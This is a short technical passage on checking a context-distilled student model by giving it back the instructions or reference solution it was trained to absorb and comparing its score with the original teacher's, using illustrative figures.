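The last check is to put the context back into the trained model's prompt and compare the result with the original teacher's score. Suppose the instructions raise the initial model's score from 9 to 43, and the trained student reaches 35 without them. If restoring them brings the student to 43, it can still use the instructions but hasn't fully absorbed them. If it stays at 35, it has probably lost some of its ability to use them. If the student reaches 43 both with and without the instructions, it may have absorbed them completely, but it may also have become insensitive to instructions in general. A different instruction, such as a request for another output format, can distinguish these cases. If the context is a reference solution, the equivalent test is to give the trained and original models new problems with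 their solutions and see whether the trained model still benefits as much as the original.
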